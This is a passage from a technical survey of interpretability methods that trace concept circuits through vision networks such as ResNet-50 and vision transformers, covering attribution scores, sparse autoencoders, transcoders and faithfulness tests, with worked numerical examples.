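Kim and colleagues chose the cosine because it depends only on direction, so patches with large activations don't dominate the score. *Decompose the Model* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier version of the score, the dot product with the later concept's vector scaled to length 1, which can give very different edges.

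Suppose a later concept has only one parent, and the sub-network has no constants. Doubling the parent's strength doubles the output without changing its direction. The cosine is therefore 1 at every strength, so the gradient and the edge weight are both zero, even though the parent alone produces the later concept. With the dot product, the edge weight equals the full alignment score. ResNet-50 does have constants, so it doesn't behave exactly this way. But the weights of all the edges into a concept still add up to the alignment score minus the score that the constants produce on their own, and this difference can be small even if the concept depends entirely on its parents.

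The cosine also makes an unrelated concept in the same patch look like a negative influence. Suppose a later concept has direction (1, 0) and one parent adds (3, 0) to the later layer. The table shows the effect of adding a second parent.

| What the second parent adds | Cosine before and after | Dot product before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Another concept, (0, 4) | 1.00 → 0.60 | 3 → 3 |
| Suppression of the later concept, (−1, 0) | 1.00 → 1.00 | 3 → 2 |

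The cosine falls when a parent leaves the later concept's own strength unchanged, and doesn't change when a parent suppresses that concept. The dot product is therefore better for finding inhibition, while the cosine is better for finding which parents make a patch resemble the later concept more than anything else.

### Interlayer insertion and deletion

To choose between attribution methods, Kim and colleagues tested whether the parents with the highest weights had the largest effect. In the deletion test, they set the parents' coefficients to zero one after another, starting with the highest weight, and ran the modified activations through the sub-network. After each step, they recorded the highest cosine similarity between the later concept and any position in the later layer. The insertion test starts with no parents and adds them in the same order. Each test produces a curve of these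 similarities, scaled so that the value with all parents present is 1.

The tests covered 100 ImageNet images and consecutive pairs among six layers of ResNet-50. Integrated gradients gave the sharpest fall under deletion and the fastest rise under insertion. The other methods tested included gradient times input, relevance propagation, DeepLIFT (which compares activations with those for a reference input) and SHAP (which averages a parent's effect over different sets of other parents).

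The insertion curve for integrated gradients sometimes rose above 1. Kim and colleagues explain that the parents with positive weights are inserted first and those with negative weights later pull the value back to 1. But an unrelated concept in the patch is enough to produce the same effect. In the first row of the table above, the cosine is 1 with the first parent alone and 0.6 with both, so the scaled curve rises to 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 before it returns to 1. A curve above 1 is therefore compatible with real inhibition but doesn't show it.

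The test is much better evidence than the path correlations in the Visual Concept Connectome, because it changes the parents and measures the child directly. However, it removes the parents from the approximation $\hat X^a$, so the results don't cover the part of the activations that the dictionary missed. A researcher can avoid this by subtracting only the parent's contribution, $u^a_{pq} v^a_q$, from the original activations. The comparison also covers only ResNet-50, although Kim and colleagues draw a graph for a large vision transformer too.

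### When two concepts are needed together

A good ranking of parents can still leave it unclear how they combine. Suppose a later concept has the value

$$\max(0,\ u_1 + u_2 - 2),$$

with $u_1 = 2$ and $u_2 = 1$, so its value is 1. Neither parent is enough at its present strength. With $u_2 = 0$ the value is max(0, 0) = 0, and with $u_1 = 0$ it is max(0, −1) = 0.

Gradient times input uses only the slope at the current values. That slope is 1 for both parents, so their contributions are 2 and 1. These add up to 3, although the concept's value is only 1, because the method leaves out the threshold of 2 that the parents together had to pass. The slope does correctly predict that raising either parent by 0.1 raises the concept by 0.1.

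Integrated gradients increase both parents' activations together, from (0, 0) to (2, 1). At a fraction $\alpha$ of full strength, the activations sum to $3\alpha$, and the concept stays at zero until $\alpha = 2/3$. The concept's gradient with respect to each parent is 1 only over the last third of the path, so the parents receive 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 and 1 × 1/3 = 1/3. These add up to the concept's value of 1, so they can be read as shares. The first parent's share is larger only because its activation is larger. The shares don't predict the effect of removing a parent. Without the second parent, the sum would be 2 and the concept would be zero, not two thirds.

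Removing a parent reduces the value from 1 to 0 in either case. Removal instead tests whether the concept could exist without that parent. The two losses add up to 2, so they are not shares of the original value.

The same parents can also combine in other ways. In every row of the table, the concept has a value of 1, and each cell gives the result for $u_1 = 2$ followed by the result for $u_2 = 1$.

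| How the parents combine | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Loss from removing one parent | Loss from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed: $\max(0, u_1 + u_2 - 2)$ | 2 and 1 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Added up: $(u_1 + u_2)/3$ | 2/3 and 1/3 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1 |
| Either is enough: $\min(1, u_1 + u_2)$ | 0 and 0 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 0 and 0 | 1 |

Integrated gradients give the same result in every row, as with the spilled pills and the frowning face, so the edge weights don't show which case applies. SHAP doesn't fully solve the problem, because it gives each parent 1/2 whether both are needed or either is enough.

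Removing two parent concepts separately and then together shows how they combine. If the losses from removing each one alone add up to more than the loss from removing both, the parents are needed together, and if they add up to less, each can substitute for the other. Testing every pair among thousands of concepts takes too long, but it is practical to select the few strongest parents of each node with integrated gradients and test only those.

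### A graph for a class and a graph for an image

An edge in the Visual Concept Connectome summarises many segments of one class by recording how often a connection has a given sign, not how large its effect is. If the distance measure detects the effects correctly, wheels that slightly strengthen a lorry concept in nine segments out of ten get an edge weight of 0.9. A crane that strengthens the concept greatly in half of the segments and weakens it slightly in the rest gets 0.5.

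Each edge in the Interlayer Concept Graph has a size and applies to one image, so the graph is the better choice for explaining a particular prediction. Because the dictionary covers the whole dataset, graphs for different images can also share nodes. Kim and colleagues found concepts such as "round head" and "bird torso" in the graphs for both a house finch and a junco. A "red" concept in a low layer fed "bird chest" and counted mainly towards the house finch, although red covered little of the picture. The Visual Concept Connectome finds concepts separately for each class, so a researcher would have to match "round head" between the two birds' graphs by hand.

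A class graph can also contain a path that no image uses. Suppose that in half of a class's images, stripes feed a "face" concept that doesn't affect the class score. In the other half, fur feeds the "face" concept, which does affect the score. Averaging over all the images produces a graph with both "stripes to face" and "face to class", which together look like a path from stripes to the class.

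Adding up positions can cause the same error within one image. If stripes feed a face on the left, and only a second face on the right affects the class score, the summed edges again suggest a route that doesn't exist. ICAT's formula calculates a value for every earlier position before adding them up. Keeping those values, and computing the score separately for each later position, would reveal the mistake but make the graph much larger.

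Class graphs are still useful for finding recurring connections. A researcher can combine their benefits with those of single-image graphs by calculating graphs for many individual images and counting how often a complete path appears, instead of averaging each edge separately.

### Neurons as nodes

Using neurons as nodes avoids a dictionary and its reconstruction error. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) starts from one picture and finds several small circuits, each meant to represent one concept in it. In a vision transformer, each hidden unit in the feed-forward part of a block counts as a neuron.

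Each circuit starts at a root neuron whose activation on the picture is among its top 1% over the dataset. To find connections, they set the neuron to zero and measure how much each neuron in the next layer falls. If neuron $i$ has an activation of $b_i$ normally and $b_i'$ after the change, its sensitivity score is

$$\frac{\max(0,\ b_i - b_i')}{\sum_k \max(0,\ b_k - b_k')}.$$

For example, if three neurons change by −3, −1 and +2, their scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A second score is the share of the source neuron's top images that are also top images for the target. Kwon and colleagues keep a connection if the first score is unusually high and the second is above average. They repeat the search from every neuron they reach until no new connections appear.

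One picture of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. In a vision transformer, a circuit from a picture of a cauliflower linked round patterns with turtle shells and cherry tomatoes.

Kwon and colleagues then set the neurons in the circuits to zero for 100 ImageNet pictures. In ResNet-50, the average class score dropped from 17.2 to 6.4. Zeroing the same number of neurons left it at 15.7 when they were chosen at random and 16.1 when they were chosen from outside the circuits. In three transformers, zeroing the circuits lowered average accuracy from 73.6% to 39.7%, while zeroing random neurons lowered it to 72.8%.

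These are large effects, but the control is too weak. The circuits start from neurons that are unusually active on the picture, and removing active neurons does more damage than removing inactive ones, whether or not the neurons are connected. Equally active neurons from outside the circuits would make a better comparison. The experiment also doesn't show that the circuits are enough to produce the prediction. Testing that would require removing everything else.

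Kwon and colleagues tested the edges separately, in the last block of ResNet-50. Removing the highest-scoring edges lowered the network's performance and adding them raised it, although performance changed slightly faster when a competing gradient-based method ranked the edges. In a survey of 33 people, 70% agreed that the circuits showed more meaningful and diverse concepts than the Visual Concept Connectome did.

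Comparing top images removes connections that are hard to interpret, but it is biased towards concepts that stay the same from layer to layer. If a later neuron responds only to wheels and asphalt together, its top images may not be among the top images for wheels, so the method can drop a real connection. The sensitivity score misses redundant connections, because when either of two parents is enough to activate a neuron, removing one changes nothing. Polysemantic neurons can also lead a circuit into unrelated concepts. For example, a circuit for clocks that passes through a ResNet-50 channel that responds to both clocks and cauliflowers can continue into neurons for cauliflowers, although comparing top images should catch some of these cases.

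### Filters with a list of concepts

*ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) also uses convolutional filters, each of which produces one channel, but describes every filter by a list of predefined concepts. For handwritten digits, the list has 21 concepts, from strokes and shapes to the digits themselves. An edge in the graph means that concept $i$ in one filter turns into concept $j$ in a filter of the next layer.

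To describe a filter, the method creates a picture of the pattern the filter has learned, lays it over the input image, and runs the result through the whole network. An attention module, trained together with the network, then scores every concept, so the method doesn't work on an ordinary pretrained classifier without adding and training such a module.

For two filters in neighbouring layers, they calculate the rank correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between the first filter's scores for concept $i$ and the second filter's scores for concept $j$ over many images. They turn these correlations into a transition matrix,

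$$T_{ij} = \frac{|\rho_{ij}| + \epsilon}{\sum_t (|\rho_{it}| + \epsilon)},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. In one example, "vertical stroke" and "curve" lead to "cornered shape", which leads to "digit 7".

These transitions measure correlation, not how much one filter contributes to another. The calculation doesn't use the weight connecting the two filters, and their scores often rise and fall together simply because they come from the same images. Because the calculation takes the absolute value, a correlation of −0.9 also counts as a strong transition. Dividing by the row's total removes information about overall strength, so correlations of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 give nearly the same row as 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 if $\epsilon$ is small enough.

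The symmetry of correlation probably also explains why Mu and colleagues found many "backward" transitions, from complex concepts in an early layer to simple ones in a later layer. They take these transitions as a sign that the two levels interact in both directions, but information in these networks moves only forwards. "Digit 7" in one layer can correlate with "vertical stroke" in the next without any such interaction, because sevens contain vertical strokes.

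To test whether the transitions matter, Mu and colleagues set the weights between linked filters to zero. In a three-layer network that classified digits as even or odd, removing nearly 30% of the connections this way reduced accuracy from 99.6% to about 50%. When they instead removed connections without a transition, accuracy was still around 60% after 95% were gone. In this network, the correlations do identify connections that matter, whatever the reason.

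The result for a five-layer network that separates carnivores from herbivores is less clear. Removing linked connections didn't make accuracy drop fastest, but accuracy eventually fell to 40%, which Mu and colleagues describe as worse than guessing. Since 60% of the pictures belong to one class, the damaged network may simply have been predicting the rarer class every time, which would score exactly 40%.

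The four methods also differ in whether an edge can show that one concept suppresses another.

| Method | Nodes | What an edge measures | How suppression appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Concept Connectome | Cluster centres for one class | How often a step along the earlier CAV moves closer to the later centre | As a weight below 0.5 |
| Interlayer Concept Graph | Concept vectors for the whole dataset | Share of the alignment score | As a negative weight, mixed with the effect of unrelated concepts |
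| Granular Concept Circuits | Neurons | Fall in the later neuron when the earlier one is set to zero | Not shown |
| ConceptFlow | Concepts within filters | Strength of a rank correlation | As an ordinary transition |

For example, InceptionV1 has paths for left-facing and right-facing dog heads that inhibit each other. Granular Concept Circuits would leave out the inhibiting connections, and ConceptFlow would not distinguish them from supporting ones. An Interlayer Concept Graph that uses the dot product would give the inhibiting connections negative weights if its dictionary has separate concepts for the two directions.

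## Tracing features through vision transformers

Calculating an edge of the Interlayer Concept Graph requires running the part of the network between two layers. But in a vision transformer, some edges need only a dot product, because each layer adds its output to a token's vector instead of replacing it.

### The residual stream

In ViT-B/16, each token's vector passes through 12 blocks. A block has two parts. Its attention heads bring in content from other tokens, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network, then processes each token separately. Both parts read the token's vector and add their results to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, write it as

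$$r^{(\ell+1)} = r^{(\ell)} + \sum_h a_h^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)},$$

where $r^{(\ell)}$ is the token's vector before block $\ell$, $a_h^{(\ell)}$ is the output of attention head $h$ and $m^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the MLP.

The vector that reaches a late block is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs added. Suppose the token starts at (1, 0), a head adds (0, 2), and an MLP adds (1, −1), for a total of (2, 1). The dot product of this total with a later reading direction of (0.5, 1) is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. Taking the dot product with each part separately gives the contributions to that reading: 0.5 from the starting vector, 2 from the head and −0.5 from the MLP, which add up to the same 2.

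Each head and MLP first applies layer normalisation (LayerNorm) to the vector, subtracting the average of the vector's entries and dividing by their standard deviation. That divisor depends on the whole vector, so the contributions add up only if the divisor is fixed at its value for the given picture. ResNet-50 also adds each block's output to the block's input, but it applies a ReLU after every addition, so the sums don't pass unchanged from block to block.

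### SAE latents in every layer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025) describes the residual stream using one TopK SAE per layer. The researchers trained SAEs on DINOv2, CLIP and a ViT supervised with class labels, and chose those that explained more than 85% of the variance.

They then inspected the latents by hand. For each layer, raters judged 640 visualisations of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Sixteen people with no background in the field made similar judgements, and both groups found latents clearly easier to interpret than neurons in every layer. Latents in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, because some responded to things like the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

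The researchers also labelled 200 latents per layer in each model, about 6,600 in total. The images that activated a latent most strongly were often useless for early layers, where a latent might be active on a single patch, so the researchers displayed the top patches as well. One latent in the first layer responded to L-shaped corners, but only if the whole corner fell inside one patch. A latent five layers later responded to the foreheads of many kinds of animals.

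To connect the latents, the method scores the edge from a latent $u$ to a latent $d$ in the next layer as

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u'),$$

where $m$ is the class score minus the average score of all classes, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. If $u$ is 3 with a median of 1, each unit of $u$ raises $d$ by 0.5, and each unit of $d$ raises $m$ by 2, the edge is 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2. It measures how much $u$ affects the class score through $d$, so an edge can be small because $d$ hardly matters to the class, even if $u$ strongly affects $d$. To explain a latent instead of a class, a user can replace $m$ with that latent's activation.

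An image with 197 tokens has 38,809 pairs of tokens, and each pair could have its own edge between the same two latents. The method adds these edges together, using a shortcut in the gradient calculation that gives the total without computing each edge separately. This makes the calculation about 200 times faster and reduces the time per image to a few seconds. However, summing over tokens can produce a route that no single token follows, as in the earlier example with two faces. It also hides what the class token receives from particular patches.

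To build a circuit, the method selects the $k$ most important latents in the last layer, then the $k$ latents in the layer below with the largest total edge weight to them, and repeats this step down to the first layer. It also treats each SAE's reconstruction error as a node, though this error can't be labeled with a concept.

With three latents per layer, the circuit for a picture of a Granny Smith apple contains mostly green detectors up to layer 5, detectors for round shapes from layer 6, detectors for round fruits in layer 8 and a latent specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9 (the layers are numbered from 0). In a circuit for a tabby cat, latents for whiskers and a cat's eye feed a cat face latent, which feeds a "tabby" latent along with latents for stripes and fur. In another circuit, which explains a latent for the upper half of a curve, colour contrast detectors feed a line detector,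 which feeds a simpler curve detector, much as in InceptionV1.

### How faithful the circuits are

A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the class score that remains when only the circuit's latents keep their values:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $G$ is the full set of latents and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit. If $m$ is 10 with all latents, 2 with none and 8 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 6/8, or 75%. The table gives results for 1,500 ImageNet pictures.

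| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random latents | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Latents ranked by their total effect, plain gradients | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Latents ranked by edges, plain gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Latents ranked by edges, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Neurons ranked by edges, corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from correcting the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers. The method does this with LibraGrad, which cuts or rescales some of the paths in the backward pass. The resulting edges no longer reflect the network's exact gradients, but they give better circuits.

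These percentages summarise circuits of eleven sizes, from no latents to all of them, so they don't mean that the small graphs with three latents per layer reproduce 94% of a class score.

Faithfulness also concerns only the final score. To test the connections, the researchers removed a circuit's latents in one layer and measured how much the activations of its latents in later layers fell. They fell by about 54% on average in all three models, compared with 31–36% for random circuits. This is good evidence that the selected latents depend on one another, but the test removes a whole layer of the circuit at a time, so it doesn't confirm any single edge.

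### Removing a spurious cue

ImageNet pictures of freight cars often show graffiti, and the circuit for one such picture contained latents for graffiti, containers and wheels. The researchers examined one picture for each of seven classes already known to have misleading cues, such as eucalyptus for koalas and bird feeders for hummingbirds. In each circuit, they identified the latent for the cue by hand and ablated it.

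They then compared pictures of each class with pictures that contained only its cue, using AUC, the probability that a random picture of the class gets a higher class score than a random picture of the cue alone. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, close to the 0.917 of SpuFix, which analyses all of a class's training images. One picture per class was enough to find latents that also mattered for other pictures.

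Overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%, but this is a weak check for side effects. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 pictures, of which only 350 belong to the seven classes. A loss of 0.1 percentage points is about 50 pictures. If all of them came from the seven classes, accuracy on those classes would have fallen by about 14 points. Measuring accuracy on the affected classes separately would be a better check. The test also started from known cues, so it doesn't show how often a user would notice an unknown one.

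### Transcoders

A residual-stream SAE describes the running sum of everything earlier layers have added. If an early layer adds "green", later dictionaries will probably contain "green" too, and an edge between two "green" latents may only show that the network kept the concept. In the Granny Smith circuit, the strongest edges led to the latent with the most similar direction for all but three pairs of layers.

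To see how an MLP turns some concepts into others, a researcher has to deal with its neurons, each of which has its own nonlinearity. An SAE latent usually combines a very large number of them, so the slope between a latent before the MLP and one after it changes from picture to picture. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this by replacing the MLP with a wider, sparser network. Their transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but a different target:

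$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_k(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{y} = W_d z + b_d, \qquad \text{loss} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|^2.$$

This is the TopK version. An SAE reconstructs its input $x$, while a transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

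Each transcoder latent has a reading direction in the MLP's input and a writing direction in its output, and that output goes into the residual stream. The direct contribution of a latent $s$ to a latent $t$ in a later layer is therefore

$$z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t),$$

the activation of $s$ times the dot product of its writing direction $d_s$ with the reading direction $e_t$ of $t$. Suppose an "animal fur" latent has an activation of 2 and a writing direction of (0.6, 0.8), and a later "cat face" latent has a reading direction of (0.5, 0). The dot product is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.3, so fur contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If other sources contribute 1.1 and the constant is −0.2, the cat-face latent has a value of 1.5.

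The activation depends on the picture, but the dot product is always 0.3. A researcher can therefore calculate the dot product from the weights alone and use it to find possible connections. Most of these will be meaningless, because with tens of thousands of latents in 768 dimensions, most pairs of directions overlap slightly, even if the two latents are never active in the same picture. A meaningful connection needs both a sizeable dot product and pictures in which the source is active.

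### What the edge formula holds fixed

The formula for a direct contribution covers one token, but attention also carries a latent's output to other tokens. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, a software library for language models, use a more general formula,

$$z_s\,(d_s^{\top} J\, e_t),$$

where the matrix $J$ describes every route from the first MLP's output to the later MLP's input. They calculate $J$ with the nonlinear steps frozen at their values for the given input. If a head gives the fur token a weight of 0.5 and copies the fur direction unchanged, fur contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3 to the cat-face latent on the receiving token.

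Freezing the attention weights leaves out what caused them. Suppose an "ear" latent raises the weight that the class token gives to a patch with a cat's eye from 0.2 to 0.8. Three quarters of the eye signal then depends on the ear, but the formula gives all the credit to the eye. AttnLRP would assign some of it to the ear. Draye and colleagues list the frozen attention as a limitation of their graphs.

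The formula also assumes that the same latents remain selected. Suppose the cat-face latent has a value of 1.5 and needs at least 1.2 to stay among the top $k$. Removing fur lowers its value to 0.9, so another latent takes its place and the cat-face latent's activation falls to 0. The formula predicts a drop of 0.6, but the actual drop is 1.5. A latent that just missed the cut-off doesn't appear in the graph, even if one more source would have activated it.

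LayerNorm's divisor is held fixed too. Removing a large contribution can make the divisor smaller, which strengthens everything else in the next layer's input. The edges therefore add up correctly for the original picture, but they are only estimates of what would happen if someone changed it. The edges between latents also omit any part of the MLP's output that the transcoder does not predict.

### Writing to several layers

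If several MLPs add to the same concept, ordinary transcoders tend to have a separate latent for it in each layer, which fills a graph with near-duplicates. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent still reads from one layer but can write to its own layer and every later one. The prediction for layer $j$ is

$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i \le j} W_d^{\,i \to j} z_i,$$

with a separate set of writing directions for each pair of layers. A model with 12 layers needs 78 such sets instead of 12. With 12,288 latents per layer and 768 numbers per direction, that comes to about 736 million numbers instead of 113 million.

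Anthropic introduced cross-layer transcoders for language models. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (April 2026), Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues tested them on CLIP. They trained the transcoders on the original model's activations, then replaced its MLPs with them and let each replacement's errors pass on to the next. CLIP classified images by comparing them with the class names. The table gives ViT-B/32's accuracy with 128 active latents per token in each layer.

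| MLPs replaced | Tokens | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.7% | 43.1% | 80.4% |
| Last 2 | All | 61.2% | 43.1% | 80.6% |
| Last 5 | All | 62.1% | 43.1% | 80.4% |
| Last 9 | All | 54.8% | 41.3% | 75.4% |
| All 12 | All | 51.1% | 39.1% | 68.9% |
| All 12 | Class token only | 61.7% | 43.4% | 80.9% |

Accuracy stayed close to the original when the transcoders replaced the last five MLPs, but fell by up to 11.5 percentage points when they replaced all twelve for every token. A graph from the first layer to the last therefore describes a noticeably less accurate classifier than the original. The class-token result is less impressive than it looks, because the original MLPs still processed all the patches, and attention could pass those MLPs' output to the class token in every block.

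Ordinary transcoders did slightly better in the hardest setting, with 53.9%, 39.5% and 70.1% on the three datasets. The drop in accuracy also depends on the model and on how the transcoder selects its latents. In ViT-B/16, which cuts pictures into smaller patches, replacing all the MLPs lowered ImageNet-100 accuracy from 84.3% to 83.1% when the transcoders used learned thresholds, and to 70.8% when they kept the largest values of either sign.

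Chatzoudis and colleagues also measured how much each earlier layer's latents contributed to a prediction. Their score has the same form as the sharing ratio for convolutional networks. For patches, most of each layer's predicted output came from that layer's own latents, while the output for the class token came from the latents of many layers.

They tested the scores on the final layer. On ImageNet-100, leaving out the highest-scoring source layer lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four preserved accuracy. The pattern was weaker on COCO, where leaving out the top layer led to a drop of only 0.3 points, and on CIFAR-100, where keeping only the top four still led to a drop of 1.4 points. The scores rank whole layers and don't identify individual concepts.

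A cross-layer latent can also bypass steps that the network uses. Suppose layer 3 detects wheels, layer 5 combines them with a cab into "lorry", and the MLP in layer 9 responds to "lorry". If nearly all wheels in the training data belong to lorries, a wheel latent in layer 3 could learn to predict layer 9's output directly. The graph would then omit the step in layer 5, and good reconstruction would not reveal the omission.

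### How CLIP recognises "angry"

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (October 2026), Ding, Ma and colleagues used ordinary transcoders to study concepts that have no appearance of their own. An icon for "angry", for example, might show a red face and flames. The researchers wanted to find out whether a model first recognises these concrete things and then uses them to recognise the abstract concept.

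One study collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts and used a language model to list the concrete things visible in each icon. It then traced circuits in CLIP and DINOv2 for 100 concepts in each of three groups: pictures without the concept's name, pictures of the written name, and mixtures of the two. The transcoders had 49,152 latents per layer. Replacing all 12 of CLIP's MLPs with transcoders lowered accuracy on the icons only from 74.3% to 72.9%.

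This is a much smaller loss than in the April test, but the transcoders also used 1,024 active latents per token instead of 128. Because the vectors they predict have only 768 dimensions, a transcoder with 1,024 active latents can fit its target using many combinations of wrong directions, as the SAEs with a large $k$ did in Bal's toy model. The high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that individual latents match the steps of the original computation.

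Ding and colleagues start from the score for the abstract concept, trace positive edges backwards, and divide credit in proportion to their weights. If "angry" has edges of 0.6 from fire, 0.2 from a face and −0.5 from a smile, fire receives 0.75 of the credit and the face 0.25. The graph omits the smile, although it is evidence against anger. They then divide fire's 0.75 among its own sources in the same way. Circuits contained 162 latents on average, ranging from 16 to 643.

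Colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and the share of objects, text and abstract concepts rose gradually with depth. One path for "merry" ended with a latent labelled "snowflake, white". In CLIP, pictures of written words followed a different kind of path, from strokes to letters to the concept. This shift to text was much weaker in DINOv2, which was trained without captions.

Most of the credit was in the early and middle layers, partly because of how the method counts it. Credit moves only backwards, so early layers receive it from all the layers above them, while late latents receive it only from the few steps after them.

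The labels may also make the paths look more coherent than they are. Ding and colleagues correlate each latent's activations with the listed words, then allow only words for things visible in the current picture. A latent that responds to both red and circles is labeled "red" whenever the picture has no circle, so the graph doesn't show that it also responds to circles.

To check the labels, three people judged 300 links between a concrete label and an abstract concept. Where a majority agreed, they found a specific relation in 74.6% of the links, compared with 22.9% when the researchers swapped in an unrelated concept. But designers choose objects for an icon because they suggest its concept, so almost any visible object would score higher than that control. Comparing high-credit labels with low-credit labels from the same icon would be a better test of the circuits.

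The interventions give stronger evidence. Adding noise to the latents on the highest-credit paths, accounting for up to half of the total credit, cut the probability of the correct concept to about a seventh at one noise level. The same noise had a far smaller effect on a matched random selection. However, the circuits are incomplete, because the researchers had to add 3–4% of strongly active latents from outside the circuit to nearly restore the score.

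### Circuits made of heads and MLPs

Żukowska and colleagues' Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery) instead uses the network's own attention heads and MLPs as nodes. An edge is one component's contribution to the input of a later component. The method therefore needs no dictionary and has no reconstruction error, but its nodes have no concepts assigned to them.

Vi-CD starts with pairs of pictures. One shows an object, such as a zebra, and the other shows the same scene after an image-editing model has removed the object and filled the gap. For each edge, Vi-CD replaces the contribution from the original picture with the one from the edited picture. If the class score barely changes, it drops the edge.

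For example, suppose a late MLP receives 3 from one head and 1 from another in the zebra picture, but 0.5 and 0.9 in the edited picture. Replacing the first contribution lowers the total from 4 to 1.5, while replacing the second lowers it only to 3.9. If the class score follows these totals, only the first edge stays in the circuit. The background is nearly the same in both pictures, so the method finds connections that depend on the object and tends to miss those that depend on its surroundings, such as a model's use of the track to recognise a freight car.

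Testing every pair of heads would take too long, so Vi-CD treats all the heads in a block as a single receiver. This leaves about 2,000 edges in a model with 12 blocks of 12 heads. In a ViT trained on class labels, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges classified pictures of their own class almost perfectly. The best competing method needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy.

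This test uses only pictures of the target class, so a circuit that output "zebra" for every picture would also pass. Running the circuit on pictures of horses would show whether it recognises zebras or is just biased towards that output. There is some evidence that the circuits are specific to their classes. The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared more edges with each other than with the circuit for a revolver, and combining the circuits of two classes let the model tell those classes apart. Circuits for the same class also varied with the sample of pictures used to find them, sharing 60–80% of their combined edges.

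Vi-CD was most useful against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on a picture. Żukowska and colleagues found the circuits that carried the written word in CLIP, measured how the text changed their activations, and subtracted that change. With large text, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. With text on a border around the picture, the defence worked almost as well, but ordinary accuracy fell from 57.1% to 49.9%. Random circuits of the same size didn't provide this defence.

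The choice between the two kinds of circuit depends on what a user wants to know.

| Question | Circuit of latents | Circuit of heads and MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Which concepts led to the prediction? | Named concepts, if the dictionary is good | No direct answer |
| Which parts of the network carried the information? | Layers, but usually not individual heads | Individual heads and MLPs |
| Is there a misleading cue? | Yes, if a latent represents it | Only if the picture pairs differ in that cue |
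| What can a user change? | One concept | One connection, with everything it carries |

A researcher can also combine Vi-CD with methods that divide a connection into concepts. For example, Vi-CD might show that the model's output for a class depends on the connection from the MLP in layer 4 to the MLP in layer 9. A transcoder for layer 4 writes that MLP's output as a sum of latents, so the dot products of each latent's output vector with layer 9's reading directions divide the connection into concepts. If the connection starts at an attention head, the singular vectors of the head's weights can divide it similarly, although they can mix unrelated concepts.

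## Classifiers built so that concept contributions add up

In an ordinary network, an attribution from one concept to another is usually an estimate, because the dictionary misses part of the activations and the constants that a layer adds belong to no concept. FaCT, the classifier introduced with the C² score, instead makes each class score exactly the sum of its concepts' contributions by placing sparse dictionaries inside a network of B-cos layers.

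### The B-cos transform

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replaced the dot product in each neuron with

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = (\hat w \cdot x)\,|\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1},$$

where $x$ is the neuron's input and $\hat w$ is its weight vector scaled to length 1. With $B = 1$ this is an ordinary dot product. A larger $B$, usually 2, shrinks the output when the weights and the input point in different directions.

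For example, the input (3, 4) has length 5. A neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8) points the same way, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. A neuron with weights (1, 0) has a dot product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so with $B = 2$ its output is only 1.8. A neuron's output can't exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only when the weights point the same way as the input. Training raises the score of the correct class, which pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class.

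The transform is nonlinear when $B$ is above 1, so the network can do without ReLUs. It also has no constants.

### One matrix for each picture

The cosine depends on the input, but for any given input it is a fixed number. For (3, 4), the second neuron multiplies its weights (1, 0) by 0.6, so it acts like an ordinary neuron with weights (0.6, 0). Together, the two neurons act like a matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0), and their outputs are 5 and 1.8.

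Suppose the next layer has one neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8). Its dot product with (5, 1.8) is 4.44 and the cosine is 0.84, so it acts like the row (0.50, 0.67). Multiplying this row by the first layer's matrix gives (0.70, 0.40). Applied directly to the input, that is 0.70 × 3 + 0.40 × 4 = 3.7, the same output as running the two layers in turn. The same holds for any number of layers:

$$f(x) = \tilde W_L(a_L) \cdots \tilde W_2(a_2)\,\tilde W_1(x)\,x = W(x)\,x,$$

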